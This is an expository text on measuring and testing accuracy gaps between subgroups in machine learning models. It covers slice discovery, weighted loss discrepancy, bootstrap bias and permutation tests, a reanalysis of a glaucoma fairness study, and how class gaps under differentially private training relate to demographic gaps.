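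Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this by showing 15 computer science students sets of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. Some sets came from Domino, some from another algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. For each set, the students described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on. The researchers then collected photographs that fitted the description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

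The descriptions were correct for 73% of the Domino sets, 49% of the PlaneSpot sets and 35% of the random sets. Only Domino's advantage over the random sets was statistically significant.

The students also found the algorithms' sets more coherent than sets of random errors. On average, about 13 of the 20 photographs in a set fitted the student's description, compared with 9 in the random sets. But coherence didn't predict whether a description was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the algorithms' sets. Three students saw each set, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the algorithms' sets.

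Johnson and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the misleading sets. An algorithm that looks for errors may pick out the few snowy photographs that a model got wrong and leave out the many that it got right. Viewers will think of snow, even though the model may handle snow well. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) makes the same criticism, that discovered slices can be incomplete samples of the concept they seem to represent. Automatic descriptions can also be faulty, such as "a photo of setup by banana", which *HiBug2* (2025) quotes.

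The study was small, and doctors looking at X-rays might do better or worse than students looking at photographs of giraffes, but it gives an idea of the work involved. To check a description, the researchers labelled up to 40 matching photographs by hand, far less work than labelling a whole dataset. If the description is "older women", however, somebody still has to decide which people in the new sample are older women.

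### Every subgroup above a minimum size

The measure in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, which covers every possible group, puts a limit on how badly the model can treat any of them. Its formula is

MWLD = the maximum over all groups g of w(g) × |L(g) − L|

Here L(g) is the model's average loss on group g, L is its average loss on everyone, and w(g) is a weight between 0 and 1. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the part between the bars is the difference between the group's accuracy and the overall accuracy.

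The weight has to shrink for small groups, because if every group counted equally, a single misdiagnosed patient would be a group with 0% accuracy. The paper also proves that no amount of data is enough to estimate the equally weighted measure reliably. The proof starts with a population in which the measure is below one half, then adds a tiny number of people about whom the model is always wrong and an equal number about whom it is always right. These additions raise the measure to at least one half. But if the added people are rare enough, a sample will probably contain none of them, so it will look like a sample from the original population.

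One solution is a minimum size, with a weight of 1 for groups above it and 0 for the rest. The paper mostly uses a gradual version, in which the weight is the group's share of the population raised to a power k, with k above 0 and no higher than 1. Rearranging the formula then gives a guarantee for any group:

|L(g) − L| ≤ MWLD / (share of g)^k

This applies even to groups that nobody at the hospital has thought of as a group, such as left-handed patients. The maximum is also quick to calculate, because a researcher doesn't need to check every possible group. If the researcher sorts the cases by loss, the group that gives the maximum is always everyone above some point in the list or everyone below it.

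The guarantee is weak when the loss records only right and wrong. The hospital's model made 91 mistakes, and the group that gives the maximum is simply the 91 patients it got wrong. With k = 1/2,

MWLD = √0.091 × (1 − 0.091) = 0.274.

An unnamed group that makes up a tenth of the patients is guaranteed only to have an error rate at most 0.274/√0.1 = 87 points above the average of 9%, or about 96%. Setting a minimum group size of 100 patients is hardly more informative, because the worst possible group of that size consists of the 91 patients the model misclassifies and any nine others, and the model's accuracy on it is 9%.

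Both results depend only on the overall accuracy. Any other model with 909 correct predictions would get the same figures, even if it spread its mistakes evenly across race, sex and age. A loss that is larger for confident mistakes than for narrow ones is more informative, because the maximum then also depends on how bad the mistakes are. The paper also describes a version that considers only groups defined by sensitive attributes, which is more relevant to discrimination but needs the missing labels.

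Himmelreich and colleagues object on moral grounds to weighting by size in the measure by Kearns and colleagues. The weight in that measure equals the group's share of the data, as it does here when k = 1. If the highest acceptable score is 0.01, a model can be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the data and still pass. Small groups often include the people fairness measures are supposed to protect.

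Himmelreich and colleagues also argue that the weighting discourages people from collecting data. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for a minority that makes up 1% of the data. The weighted difference is 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007. If the developers collect more data, so that the minority makes up 20%, and the two accuracies stay the same, the weighted difference rises to 0.14, which makes the model look twenty times less fair.

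When gaps are weighted by subgroup size, a finer division can also make a disparity look smaller. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) gives an example with 256 people, one for each combination of eight yes/no attributes. An algorithm puts everyone with a "no" on the first attribute into one cluster and everyone else into another. The weighted gap is 1/2 when measured on the 128 people with a "no", but 1/256 when measured on the 256 separate combinations.

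A smaller k gives small groups more protection, but it requires more data. In the paper's proof, the number of cases needed to estimate the measure to within ε grows in proportion to 1/ε^(2 + 2/k). For an error of 0.1, going from k = 1 to k = 1/2 multiplies that number by about a hundred.

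## Calculating the gap and its uncertainty

Once a researcher has settled on the subgroups, the accuracy gap takes very little arithmetic. If the model got c_g of the n_g test cases in subgroup g right, with refusals counted as wrong, its accuracy there is a_g = c_g/n_g, and

gap = max a_g − min a_g.

The researcher should also work out how far off each accuracy could be by chance. Its standard error is √(a_g(1 − a_g)/n_g).

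Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) reviewed the available software in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* and found that neither Fairlearn nor LinkedIn's fairness toolkit gave any uncertainty for its summary of the differences between groups.

A standard error is the typical distance between the accuracy measured on a sample and the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar cases. In the hospital example from the start, it is 1.1 points for subgroup 1 (380 right out of 400) and 4.6 points for subgroup 4 (70 out of 100). The standard error of the difference is √(1.1² + 4.6²) = 4.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured 25-point difference, so the true difference could plausibly be from 16 to 34 points.

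The formula for the standard error fails for very small groups. If a model gets all 20 members of a subgroup right, the standard error is zero, even though 20 cases are too few to show that the model is always right. The *meval* toolbox for testing medical imaging models (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) uses the Wilson interval instead, which here runs from 84% to 100%.

### Variants of the measure

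Several other measures summarise the same accuracies. These are their values for the hospital's four subgroups, with accuracies of 95%, 93%, 90% and 70%:

| Measure | Formula | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy gap | max a_g − min a_g | 25.0 points |
| Overall minus worst | overall accuracy − min a_g | 20.9 points |
| Log ratio | ln(max a_g / min a_g) | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation | √(sum of (a_g − mean)² / (K − 1)), for K subgroups | 11.5 points |
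| Mean absolute deviation | average distance of a_g from the mean | 8.5 points |

The maximum class-wise discrepancy is the first of these, with the classes as subgroups.

Fairlearn's `to_overall` option returns the largest distance between any group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. At the hospital, this is overall accuracy minus the worst group's accuracy. This measure depends on how many patients from each group are in the test set. If subgroup 4 had 200 patients instead of 100, and the model still got 70% of them right, overall accuracy would fall to 89.0% and the measure would shrink from 20.9 to 19.0 points, even though accuracy would be unchanged in every group. Lum and colleagues avoid this by comparing each group with the unweighted average of the groups, which is 87% here and puts subgroup 4 17 points below it.

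The accuracy gap uses only the best and worst subgroups, while the standard deviation uses all of them, so the two can move in opposite directions. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *CILIATE*, trained an image classifier in five steps, adding 20 classes each time, and found that it became much less accurate on the older classes. Between the fourth and fifth steps, the maximum class-wise discrepancy fell from 0.89 to 0.87, but the variance (the standard deviation squared) rose from 0.056 to 0.076. The discrepancy was already close to its limit of 1, so it had little room to rise as the classifier did badly on more classes. The standard deviation is less useful for detecting a single badly served group, because one group among fifty barely changes it.

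Kärkkäinen and Joo's maximum accuracy disparity is the log ratio. It can rank models differently from the accuracy gap:

| Best accuracy | Worst accuracy | Accuracy gap | Log ratio | Error rate, worst compared with best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 25 points | 0.31 | 6 times as high |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 25 points | 0.81 | 1.5 times as high |

The second model is far less equal by the log ratio, because its accuracy on the best group is more than twice its accuracy on the worst, but the first model is far less equal if we compare error rates instead. Both ratios are valid, though the ratio of errors is probably closer to what people care about when a mistake does serious harm and most predictions are right, as in diagnosis. The accuracy gap is the same for both models, so a researcher should report the accuracies as well.

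*Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (Xu, White and colleagues, 2020) uses a different ratio. It adds up each demographic group's recalls for all the expressions, then divides the lowest total by the highest, so 1 means parity. Because the recalls are added together, differences between groups on individual expressions can cancel out. A model that recognised 90% of happy women and 50% of angry women, and the reverse for men, would score 1.

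"Balanced accuracy" has two meanings in this literature. Kärkkäinen and Joo use it for accuracy that doesn't depend on race or gender, which they measure by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups. More often it means the average of the class recalls, as it did for Gupta and colleagues. That average is 93.3% for subgroup 1 and 67.7% for subgroup 4, a gap of 25.7 points, which is close to the gap in plain accuracy.

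The choice of metric matters more when the groups' base rates differ. Suppose a model correctly identifies 60% of ill people and 90% of healthy people in each of two groups. Its accuracy is 75% in a group where half the people are ill and 87% in a group where a tenth are ill, but its balanced accuracy is 75% in both. Sutariya and Petersen found a similar pattern in a model that classifies skin lesions. Its accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, apparently because of their base rates, but they found no significant difference in how well it ranked malignant lesions above benign ones.

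### Why the measured gap is too large

The hospital's interval of 16 to 34 points assumes that somebody decided before the test to compare subgroups 1 and 4. But to calculate the accuracy gap, the researcher picks the subgroups with the highest and lowest accuracy after seeing the results, and which subgroups those are depends partly on chance.

The measured gap, which is the highest measured subgroup accuracy minus the lowest, is larger on average than the true gap. Let b be the subgroup that the model truly serves best and w the one that it truly serves worst. The measured difference between them, a_b − a_w, equals the true gap on average. The highest measured accuracy is never below a_b and the lowest is never above a_w, so the measured gap is never smaller than a_b − a_w, and in some samples it is larger.

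The excess can be large. Take ten subgroups of 50 people each, and a model that is truly 80% accurate on every one of them, so that the true gap is zero. The standard error of each accuracy is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) = 0.0566, or 5.7 points.

The measured accuracies behave roughly like ten draws from a normal distribution with that spread. For K draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected distance between the highest and the lowest is

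R_K = ∫ [1 − Φ(x)^K − (1 − Φ(x))^K] dx,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw falls below x. For ten draws this comes to 3.08. The expected gap is therefore 3.08 × 5.66 = 17 points, with the best subgroup at about 89% and the worst at about 71%. With 1,000 people in each subgroup the standard error is 1.26 points, and the expected gap is 3.9 points.

| Subgroups | R_K | Expected gap, 50 people each | Expected gap, 1,000 people each |
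| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.13 | 6 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 2.33 | 13 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 3.08 | 17 points | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 3.73 | 21 points | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 5.02 | 28 points | 6.3 points |

A test set has a fixed size, so dividing it into more subgroups also makes each one smaller. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in every subgroup, the expected measured gap is about 4 percentage points when 5,000 people are divided into ten equal subgroups, and about 21 points when they are divided into a hundred.

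Lum and colleagues ran simulations of this kind, with 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 groups, and found that all six summary measures they tried came out too high. They point out that this also distorts comparisons. If a test set has 15 age groups and 40 languages, a model can look less fair across languages than across ages even when the true differences are the same size.

The inflation is small when the true differences are large compared with the standard errors. The hospital's subgroup 4 is 20 points below the next lowest, so it would come last in almost any sample. The only real doubt is whether subgroup 1 or 2 is the best, which adds well under a point to the expected gap.

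### Why a plain bootstrap makes it worse

The bootstrap is the usual way to get an interval for a complicated statistic. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the gap, repeat this perhaps a thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

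For the accuracy gap this doesn't work, because the bootstrap treats the measured accuracies as the truth. In the example of ten equal subgroups, chance has already spread the accuracies out. Resampling adds a second helping of chance on top of the first. Lum and colleagues derive the variance of a resampled accuracy when the true accuracy is μ:

2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

Bootstrap resampling nearly doubles the variance of each subgroup's measured accuracy from its original μ(1 − μ)/n. With ten subgroups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in each, the standard deviation rises from 5.7 to 8.0 points. The true gap is 0, but the expected measured gap is about 17 points and the expected gap in a bootstrap sample is 3.08 × 8.0, or about 25 points. The bootstrap interval almost always excludes zero, because a gap can't be negative and ten resampled accuracies are almost never identical.

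One standard correction uses the bootstrap to estimate the bias. The bootstrap gap exceeds the measured gap of 17 points by about 7 points, so subtracting the estimated bias leaves a gap of about 10 points, although the true gap is zero.

Some researchers nonetheless use the bootstrap for small groups. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) measures the largest difference between any two groups in how well a model's explanations match people's. It correctly shows that the variance of a group's average grows as the group shrinks, and gives this as the reason to use bootstrap intervals and interpret small groups cautiously. The caution is sound, but the intervals share the estimated gap's upward bias.

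### Corrections and their limits

A permutation test asks whether chance alone could produce a gap as large as the one measured. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, describe it for two groups. For an accuracy gap across any number of subgroups, it goes like this:

1. Mark each test case right or wrong, and calculate the gap.
2. Shuffle the marks among all the cases, so that each subgroup keeps its size but gets a random share of the errors.
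3. Find the highest and lowest accuracies in the shuffled data and subtract.
4. Repeat the shuffle several thousand times. The share of shuffled gaps that are at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

The best and worst subgroups are picked again after each shuffle, so the shuffled gaps are inflated just as the real one is, and the comparison is fair. The same method works when an algorithm has searched for the worst subgroup. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) reruns the whole search on every shuffled dataset and compares the best score from each, which multiplies the running time by the number of shuffles.

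DiCiccio and colleagues warn that people often misuse permutation tests. The simple version is valid for a plain proportion such as accuracy. For measures such as the false negative rate, the groups may differ in other ways, such as their numbers of positive cases, and the test can then indicate a difference in fairness that doesn't exist. They recommend testing the difference divided by an estimate of its standard error, and recalculating both after every shuffle. The test also assumes that the cases are independent, which isn't true if some patients contributed several scans. It doesn't measure the size of the true gap, and in a big enough test set even a gap of half a point will be statistically significant.

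To find out which subgroups differ, a researcher has to test them separately. Sutariya and Petersen compare each subgroup with a "complementary" one and apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. The complementary group for women under 25 is people who are neither female nor under 25, so it excludes men under 25 and women 25 or older. They also warn against choosing which subgroups to test after seeing the results, because this exaggerates differences in the same way that picking the best and worst subgroups inflates the gap.

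Another approach is to make the intervals wide enough that all of them hold at once, so that the intervals for the best and worst subgroups are valid whichever subgroups those turn out to be. With ten subgroups, the simplest version uses 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.96. The true gap is then at least the highest lower limit minus the lowest upper limit. If the best subgroup scores 89% and the worst 71%, with 50 people in each, the best subgroup's lower limit is about 77% and the worst subgroup's upper limit is about 89%, so the data are compatible with no gap. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses a more careful bootstrap to bound the disparities for a whole collection of groups simultaneously, even an infinite collection. This method avoids the plain bootstrap's problem because it doesn't treat the resampled maximum as unbiased.

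Splitting the data is easier to explain. The researcher finds the best and worst subgroups in one half of the test set, then measures the accuracy difference between those two in the other half. Luck in the first half doesn't carry over, so the result is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two chosen subgroups. They may not be the true best and worst, so on average the method understates the true gap. The estimate is also less precise because it uses only half the data. With 50 people per subgroup, each half has 25 from each, and the standard error of the difference is 11 points. If there is no true gap, the estimate will be negative about half the time, which is a sign that the ranking from the first half is unreliable.

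Lum and colleagues recommend giving up the gap and estimating the variance between groups, because its bias has an exact formula. The measured variance is on average the true variance plus the average squared standard error, so they subtract the latter:

corrected variance = measured variance − average of a_g(1 − a_g)/n_g

For the hospital, this correction lowers the standard deviation only from 11.5 to 11.2 points. In the example of ten equal subgroups, it lowers the variance from about 0.0032 to about zero. Within a bootstrap, the researcher must subtract roughly twice as much, because resampling adds random variation a second time. Lum and colleagues call the result the double-corrected estimate.

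They tested it on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups, counting how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance:

| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal accuracy, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal accuracy, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
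| Unequal accuracy, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

On the Adult income data, the uncorrected intervals showed a clear difference in true positive rates across both race and age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero. The oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test set. The drawback of using a variance is that it doesn't identify the worst-served group or measure how badly the model treats it, which is usually what an auditor wants to know.

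Small groups can also borrow information from others. *MESD* (2026), a measure of how evenly a model's explanations hold up across subgroups, replaces each small-group average with a weighted one. Applied to accuracy, the formula is

adjusted a_g = w × a_g + (1 − w) × mean accuracy, where w = n_g/(n_g + λ).

With λ = 40 and a mean of 90%, a subgroup of ten people with an accuracy of 40% gets an adjusted accuracy of 80%. This is a better estimate if the 40% was bad luck, but it hides the problem if the model really does fail most people in the subgroup. When all the subgroups are the same size, the formula multiplies the gap by w, so choosing λ by hand partly determines the adjusted gap.

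Herlihy and Dudík (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use regression to pool data across subgroups. For example, they can estimate a model's accuracy for older Black women partly from its results for other women, other Black people and other older people. They found this considerably more accurate than estimating each subgroup's accuracy separately, especially for small subgroups. The estimate will still be misleading if the model has a problem specific to older Black women that doesn't show up in the broader groups, and the data may include too few of them to reveal it.

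The crudest remedy is a minimum group size. *FOCUS* skips demographic comparisons when the smaller group has fewer than 10 members, and image-quality comparisons when it has fewer than 5. Those limits are very low, since with 10 people and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 13 percentage points. A researcher needs about 60 people in a subgroup to have an 80% chance of detecting that its accuracy is 65% when everyone else's is 80%, and more if there are many subgroups to test. But higher limits exclude more people, and Lum and colleagues object that this may further marginalise already marginalised groups.

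According to *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023), the amount of data needed to test the worst-case gap reliably can grow in proportion to the number of groups. Collecting that much may be infeasible when the groups are combinations of sex, age and race. The paper proposes a weaker guarantee that takes less data to check.

A better use of a threshold is to keep the small groups and report the uncertainty about them. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines a group's "significant excess" as the distance from zero to the nearer end of its confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. It takes its intervals from *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), which covers both large and small groups. The hospital's subgroup 4 is 23 points less accurate than the other patients, with an ordinary 95% interval of 14 to 32 points,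 so its significant excess is 14. If the subgroup had only ten patients, seven of them correctly diagnosed, the interval would include zero and the significant excess would be zero. In that case, the data would be too limited to show whether accuracy differs for the group, and a report should say so instead of listing the group as fairly treated.

### The glaucoma study

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show how much these problems can matter. In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, they trained a model to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. They measured fairness by the accuracy gap, which they call MaxAccGap. They focused on ethnicity, and their dataset has 21 non-Hispanic patients for every Hispanic one. Their main result is that giving small groups more weight in training cut the gap by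 69%, from 3.80 to 1.17 percentage points.

The test set had 2,000 patients. The published percentages fit groups of exactly 1,816 non-Hispanic patients, 76 Hispanic patients and 108 of unknown ethnicity, which makes it possible to recover the number of correct diagnoses:

| Training method | Non-Hispanic (of 1,816) | Hispanic (of 76) | Unknown (of 108) | Accuracy gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
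| Ordinary fine-tuning | 970 | 43 | 57 | 3.80 points |
| Penalty on the gap | 971 | 44 | 56 | 6.04 points |
| Extra weight for small groups | 965 | 41 | 57 | 1.17 points |
| Both | 969 | 43 | 57 | 3.80 points |

The accuracy gap shrank by 69% because the model presented as fairer got two more Hispanic patients wrong. Hispanic patients were the group with the highest accuracy, and the results for the lowest group didn't change. That lowest group consists of people with no recorded ethnicity, so the 69% figure doesn't compare two ethnic groups.

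The standard errors are about 1.2 points for non-Hispanic patients, 5.7 for Hispanic patients and 4.8 for the unknown group. With three groups, the gap always equals half the sum of the three pairwise differences, which makes the expected gap easy to calculate. If the model were equally accurate for everyone, the pairwise differences would have standard errors of 5.8, 5.0 and 7.5 points. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero is 0.80 times its standard deviation, so the expected gap is

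0.80 × (5.8 + 5.0 + 7.5)/2 = 7.3 points.

Every gap in the table is smaller than that. The study therefore provides no evidence that accuracy differed between these groups before the intervention, and so no evidence that the intervention reduced a difference.

All the models diagnosed the same patients, so some of the luck in who ended up in the test set cancels out when we compare one model with another. But the result is still unreliable. Even if those two Hispanic patients were the only ones in their group whose diagnoses changed, both changes would go the same way half the time by chance. Gu and colleagues also trained each model only once, and another run would probably change a few predictions.

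The researchers were puzzled that a medium-strength penalty on the gap widened it to 6.04 points, while weaker and stronger penalties narrowed it to about 2 points. They suggest that the medium penalty made the model favor Hispanic patients too much at the expense of others. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, though, the medium penalty produced one more correct diagnosis in the Hispanic group and one fewer in the unknown group, so noise is a simpler explanation.

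Gu and colleagues list the unreliability of small-group estimates among their limitations, but still recommend particular training methods to hospitals based on these gaps. A study would need about 2,700 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.8 points at accuracies this close to 50%.

The study's other comparisons are a little more informative. If the test set had the same mix of patients as the full dataset, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 4.8 points between White, Black and Asian patients, and the measured gap was 4.36. Between men and women, chance would produce about 1.8 points, and the measured gap was 4.51, which is two standard errors. This gap is worth following up in a larger sample. The combined training method reduced it only to 3.89.

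## Testing whether gaps between classes reveal gaps between people

A class gap can stand in for a missing demographic gap only if models with large class gaps also tend to have large demographic gaps. Arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee that, as two invented models show. Each classifies 400 people, with 100 men and 100 women in each of two classes:

| | Correct in class 1 | Correct in class 2 | Accuracy |
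| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, men | 100/100 | 100/100 | 100% |
| Model A, women | 60/100 | 60/100 | 60% |
| Model A, everyone | 160/200 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% | 80% |
| Model B, men | 95/100 | 65/100 | 80% |
| Model B, women | 95/100 | 65/100 | 80% |
| Model B, everyone | 190/200 = 95% | 130/200 = 65% | 80% |

Model A has a class gap of zero and a demographic gap of 40 points. Model B has a class gap of 30 points and a demographic gap of zero. An auditor who didn't know anyone's sex would see only the two rows for everyone, and would probably think model A was fairer.

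### When a class gap limits a demographic gap

The class gap does put a ceiling on the demographic gap under one condition: within each class, recall must be the same for every demographic group. Write r_k for the recall of class k and p_k(g) for the share of group g that belongs to class k. A group's accuracy is then

a_g = p₁(g)r₁ + p₂(g)r₂ + … + p_K(g)r_K.

The shares add up to 1, so a_g is a weighted average of the class recalls and lies between the lowest and highest recall. This holds for every group, so no two groups can differ in accuracy by more than the class gap.

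They will usually differ by much less. With two classes, the difference between groups g and h is

a_g − a_h = (p₁(g) − p₁(h)) × (r₁ − r₂).

The hospital's model found 83.0% of the enlarged hearts and cleared 94.3% of the healthy ones, a class gap of 11.3 points. If 40% of the men and 20% of the women have enlarged hearts, and the condition holds, the model is 0.20 × 11.3 ≈ 2.3 points less accurate for men. A hospital could work this out from published disease rates without knowing the sex of anyone in its test set. The difference would reach the full 11.3 points only if everyone in one group were ill and everyone in the other were healthy.

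Model B meets the condition, but model A doesn't. Suppose a group's recall in a class can differ from the class's overall recall by up to d points. Then a group's accuracy can be up to d points above the highest class recall or d points below the lowest, so the ceiling on the demographic gap rises to the class gap plus 2d. For model A, d is 20 and the class gap is zero, so the ceiling is 40 points, equal to its demographic gap.

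Real models can be far from meeting the condition. In the cardiomegaly study, recall for Black patients was 13 points above average, which would add 26 points to the ceiling. Estimating d also requires demographic labels for at least a sample of each class, so a researcher without any can't tell whether the ceiling applies.

### Early studies of private training

Research on private training is the best place to check whether class gaps and demographic gaps occur together in practice. Researchers have applied the same change in training to data with demographic groups and to data where they could compare only classes. If class gaps are a good stand-in for demographic gaps, the change should affect both in much the same way.

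Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one training example can influence a model, so that an attacker can learn little about the person behind it. Smaller values of its parameter, ε, mean more privacy. At each step, ordinary training calculates a gradient for each example, which is the adjustment that would most reduce the model's error on that example. DP-SGD, the standard differentially private method for neural networks, also clips the gradients, shrinking any above a set size, and then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

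Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, compared private and ordinary training on six tasks. They measured accuracy parity, partly because none of the tasks had an outcome that counted as an advantage. Only some of their comparisons were between groups of people:

| Task | Subgroups | Kind of gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classify faces as male or female | Lighter and darker skin | Demographic |
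| Classify faces by age | 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour | Mixed, because age is also the target |
| Classify tweets as positive or negative | Standard and African-American English | Between dialects |
| Predict the next word in a Reddit post | Users with larger and smaller vocabularies | Between people, but not demographic |
| Sort nature photographs into eight types of organism | The eight types | Class |
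| Read handwritten digits | 2s and 8s | Class |

In most of these comparisons, private training reduced accuracy more for small or difficult subgroups. The clearest figures come from the MNIST digits, where Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. Ordinary training gave 99% accuracy on 2s and 97% on 8s, a gap of 2 points. Private training gave 98% and 77%, a gap of 21 points.

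They traced this to the gradients. A batch of 256 training images contained only two or three 8s, so the model depended heavily on each of them. Early in training, the average gradient for the 8s was also at least four times as large as for the common digits, so clipping removed more of it. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on 8s to 93%, but most of the drop came from combining clipping with noise.

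This explanation isn't specific to digits, which is the best argument for treating the experiment as a warning about people. If a minority's data are rare and look different from everyone else's, a privately trained model could well be less accurate for that minority. But a small group isn't always hard to learn. Reptiles were relatively rare in the nature photographs, and the private model still did well on them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also chose the 8s because the ordinary model misclassified them more often than any other digit, so the 21-point gap is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

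Their evidence about people is less precise. They trained the gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. The 5,000 test faces had the same proportions, so only about 83 were darker-skinned, and at an accuracy of 80% the standard error for that group would be 4.4 percentage points. The darker-skinned faces also came from a different dataset, so differences in the photographs may account for part of the gap. In the tweet experiment, they made the task easier by giving 90% of the tweets an emoji that revealed both the sentiment and the dialect.

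Later researchers nevertheless reused the digit comparison as a fairness test. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) models a regulator that cares about fairness, and in one of its experiments the regulator's measure is

|π₂ − π₈|,

where π₂ and π₈ are the accuracy that 2s and 8s lose because of private training. With Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's figures, this is 20 − 1 = 19 points. It measures only how unevenly privacy affects two digits.

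### Unstable class gaps and chest X-rays

A class gap measured on one differentially private model can also be due mostly to chance. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) trained 50 models at each of several privacy levels on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. At ε = 8, overall accuracy stayed between 77% and 81%, but accuracy on individual classes varied so much across models that it was unclear which class was worst.

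The models differed in how they labelled ambiguous images. In some runs, the model labelled only about 45% of the cats correctly and often mistook the others for dogs, but about 82% of the images it labelled as cats were cats. In other runs, it overused the cat label. Ordinary models that the researchers stopped training early, at about the same overall accuracy, varied much less. The private models' results also became steadier when Berrada and colleagues averaged the model's parameters over many training steps, or when they replaced accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

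The standard errors in the previous section don't account for this problem, because it comes from random variation between training runs, which a larger test set wouldn't reduce.

Swings like these don't necessarily affect demographic gaps. Suppose a medical model correctly identifies 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones after one training run, but 60% and 100% after another. The gap between classes grows from zero to 40 points. If half of the men and half of the women are ill, and recall for each class is the same for both sexes, accuracy is 80% for men and women in both runs.

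Berrada and colleagues also questioned whether privacy itself caused the wider class gaps. Their private model was 81% accurate on CIFAR-10 and their ordinary model was 93% accurate, and less accurate models tend to do worse on their worst class. When they stopped training the ordinary model at about 80% accuracy, its accuracy on the worst class was similar to the private model's.

This was no longer true when a class was very rare. With a tenth of the usual number of cat photographs, about 500, the private model never predicted "cat", so its recall for cats was zero even though its overall accuracy was about 75%. With a tenth of the usual number of car photographs, private models did much worse on cars than ordinary models of the same overall accuracy, but with a quarter or half of the usual number, there was no such difference.

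Berrada and colleagues measured gaps between groups of people using two large collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They took a model already trained on 14 million public images and trained it privately on the X-rays. For each demographic group, they measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and subtracted it from the AUC for all patients. They did this by age and sex in both collections, and by race and type of insurance in MIMIC-CXR, with 20 training runs each.

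On average, the private models' disparities were about the same as the ordinary models', whatever the size of the group. But results on MIMIC-CXR were mixed for the largest disparity between any group and the whole population, which is closer to the accuracy gap. Private models had smaller maximum disparities by age and insurance but larger ones by race and sex. Stronger privacy also made the maximum disparities larger. The private models can fairly be described as no worse on average for the X-rays, but a hospital worried about race or sex would also want to see the maximum disparities.

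The two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to show that private training harms rare classes and spares demographic groups. The CIFAR-10 models were trained from scratch, unlike the X-ray models. The measures also differ. AUC describes how well a model ranks patients, and two groups can have the same AUC but different accuracies once a hospital sets a threshold for diagnosis.

### Private training in the 2025 studies

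Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, come closer to a direct comparison, since they ran the same tests on demographic groups and on digits. They were checking a 2023 claim by de Oliveira and colleagues that private training need not widen gaps if developers tune its settings, such as the learning rate, for private training instead of reusing settings that worked for an ordinary model. They used six datasets, with ε = 5. The table shows whether they found a statistically significant change in the accuracy gap:

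| Dataset | Subgroups | Private training widened the gap | Tuning narrowed it again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (income) | Men and women | Yes | Yes |
| LSAC (bar exam results) | Men and women | No | Yes |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | Men and women | Yes | Yes |
| ACSEmployment (employment) | People with and without a vision difficulty | No | No |
| CelebA (gender) | People with and without glasses | Yes | No |
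| MNIST (digits) | 2s and 8s | Yes | No |

On MNIST, private training widened the accuracy gap between digits, and tuning didn't help. Private training also widened the gap on two of the four datasets with demographic groups, but tuning helped on three of the four. A "no" in the table means only that the researchers didn't detect a change, but the results for digits are still a poor guide to the results for people.

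Results also differ between datasets on other measures. Private training significantly widened the difference in precision between 2s and 8s, but not between the groups in any other dataset where precision could be calculated. A variant of private training designed to reduce uneven losses also had different effects on digits and people. It narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women on Adult only before tuning, and the gap between digits only after tuning.

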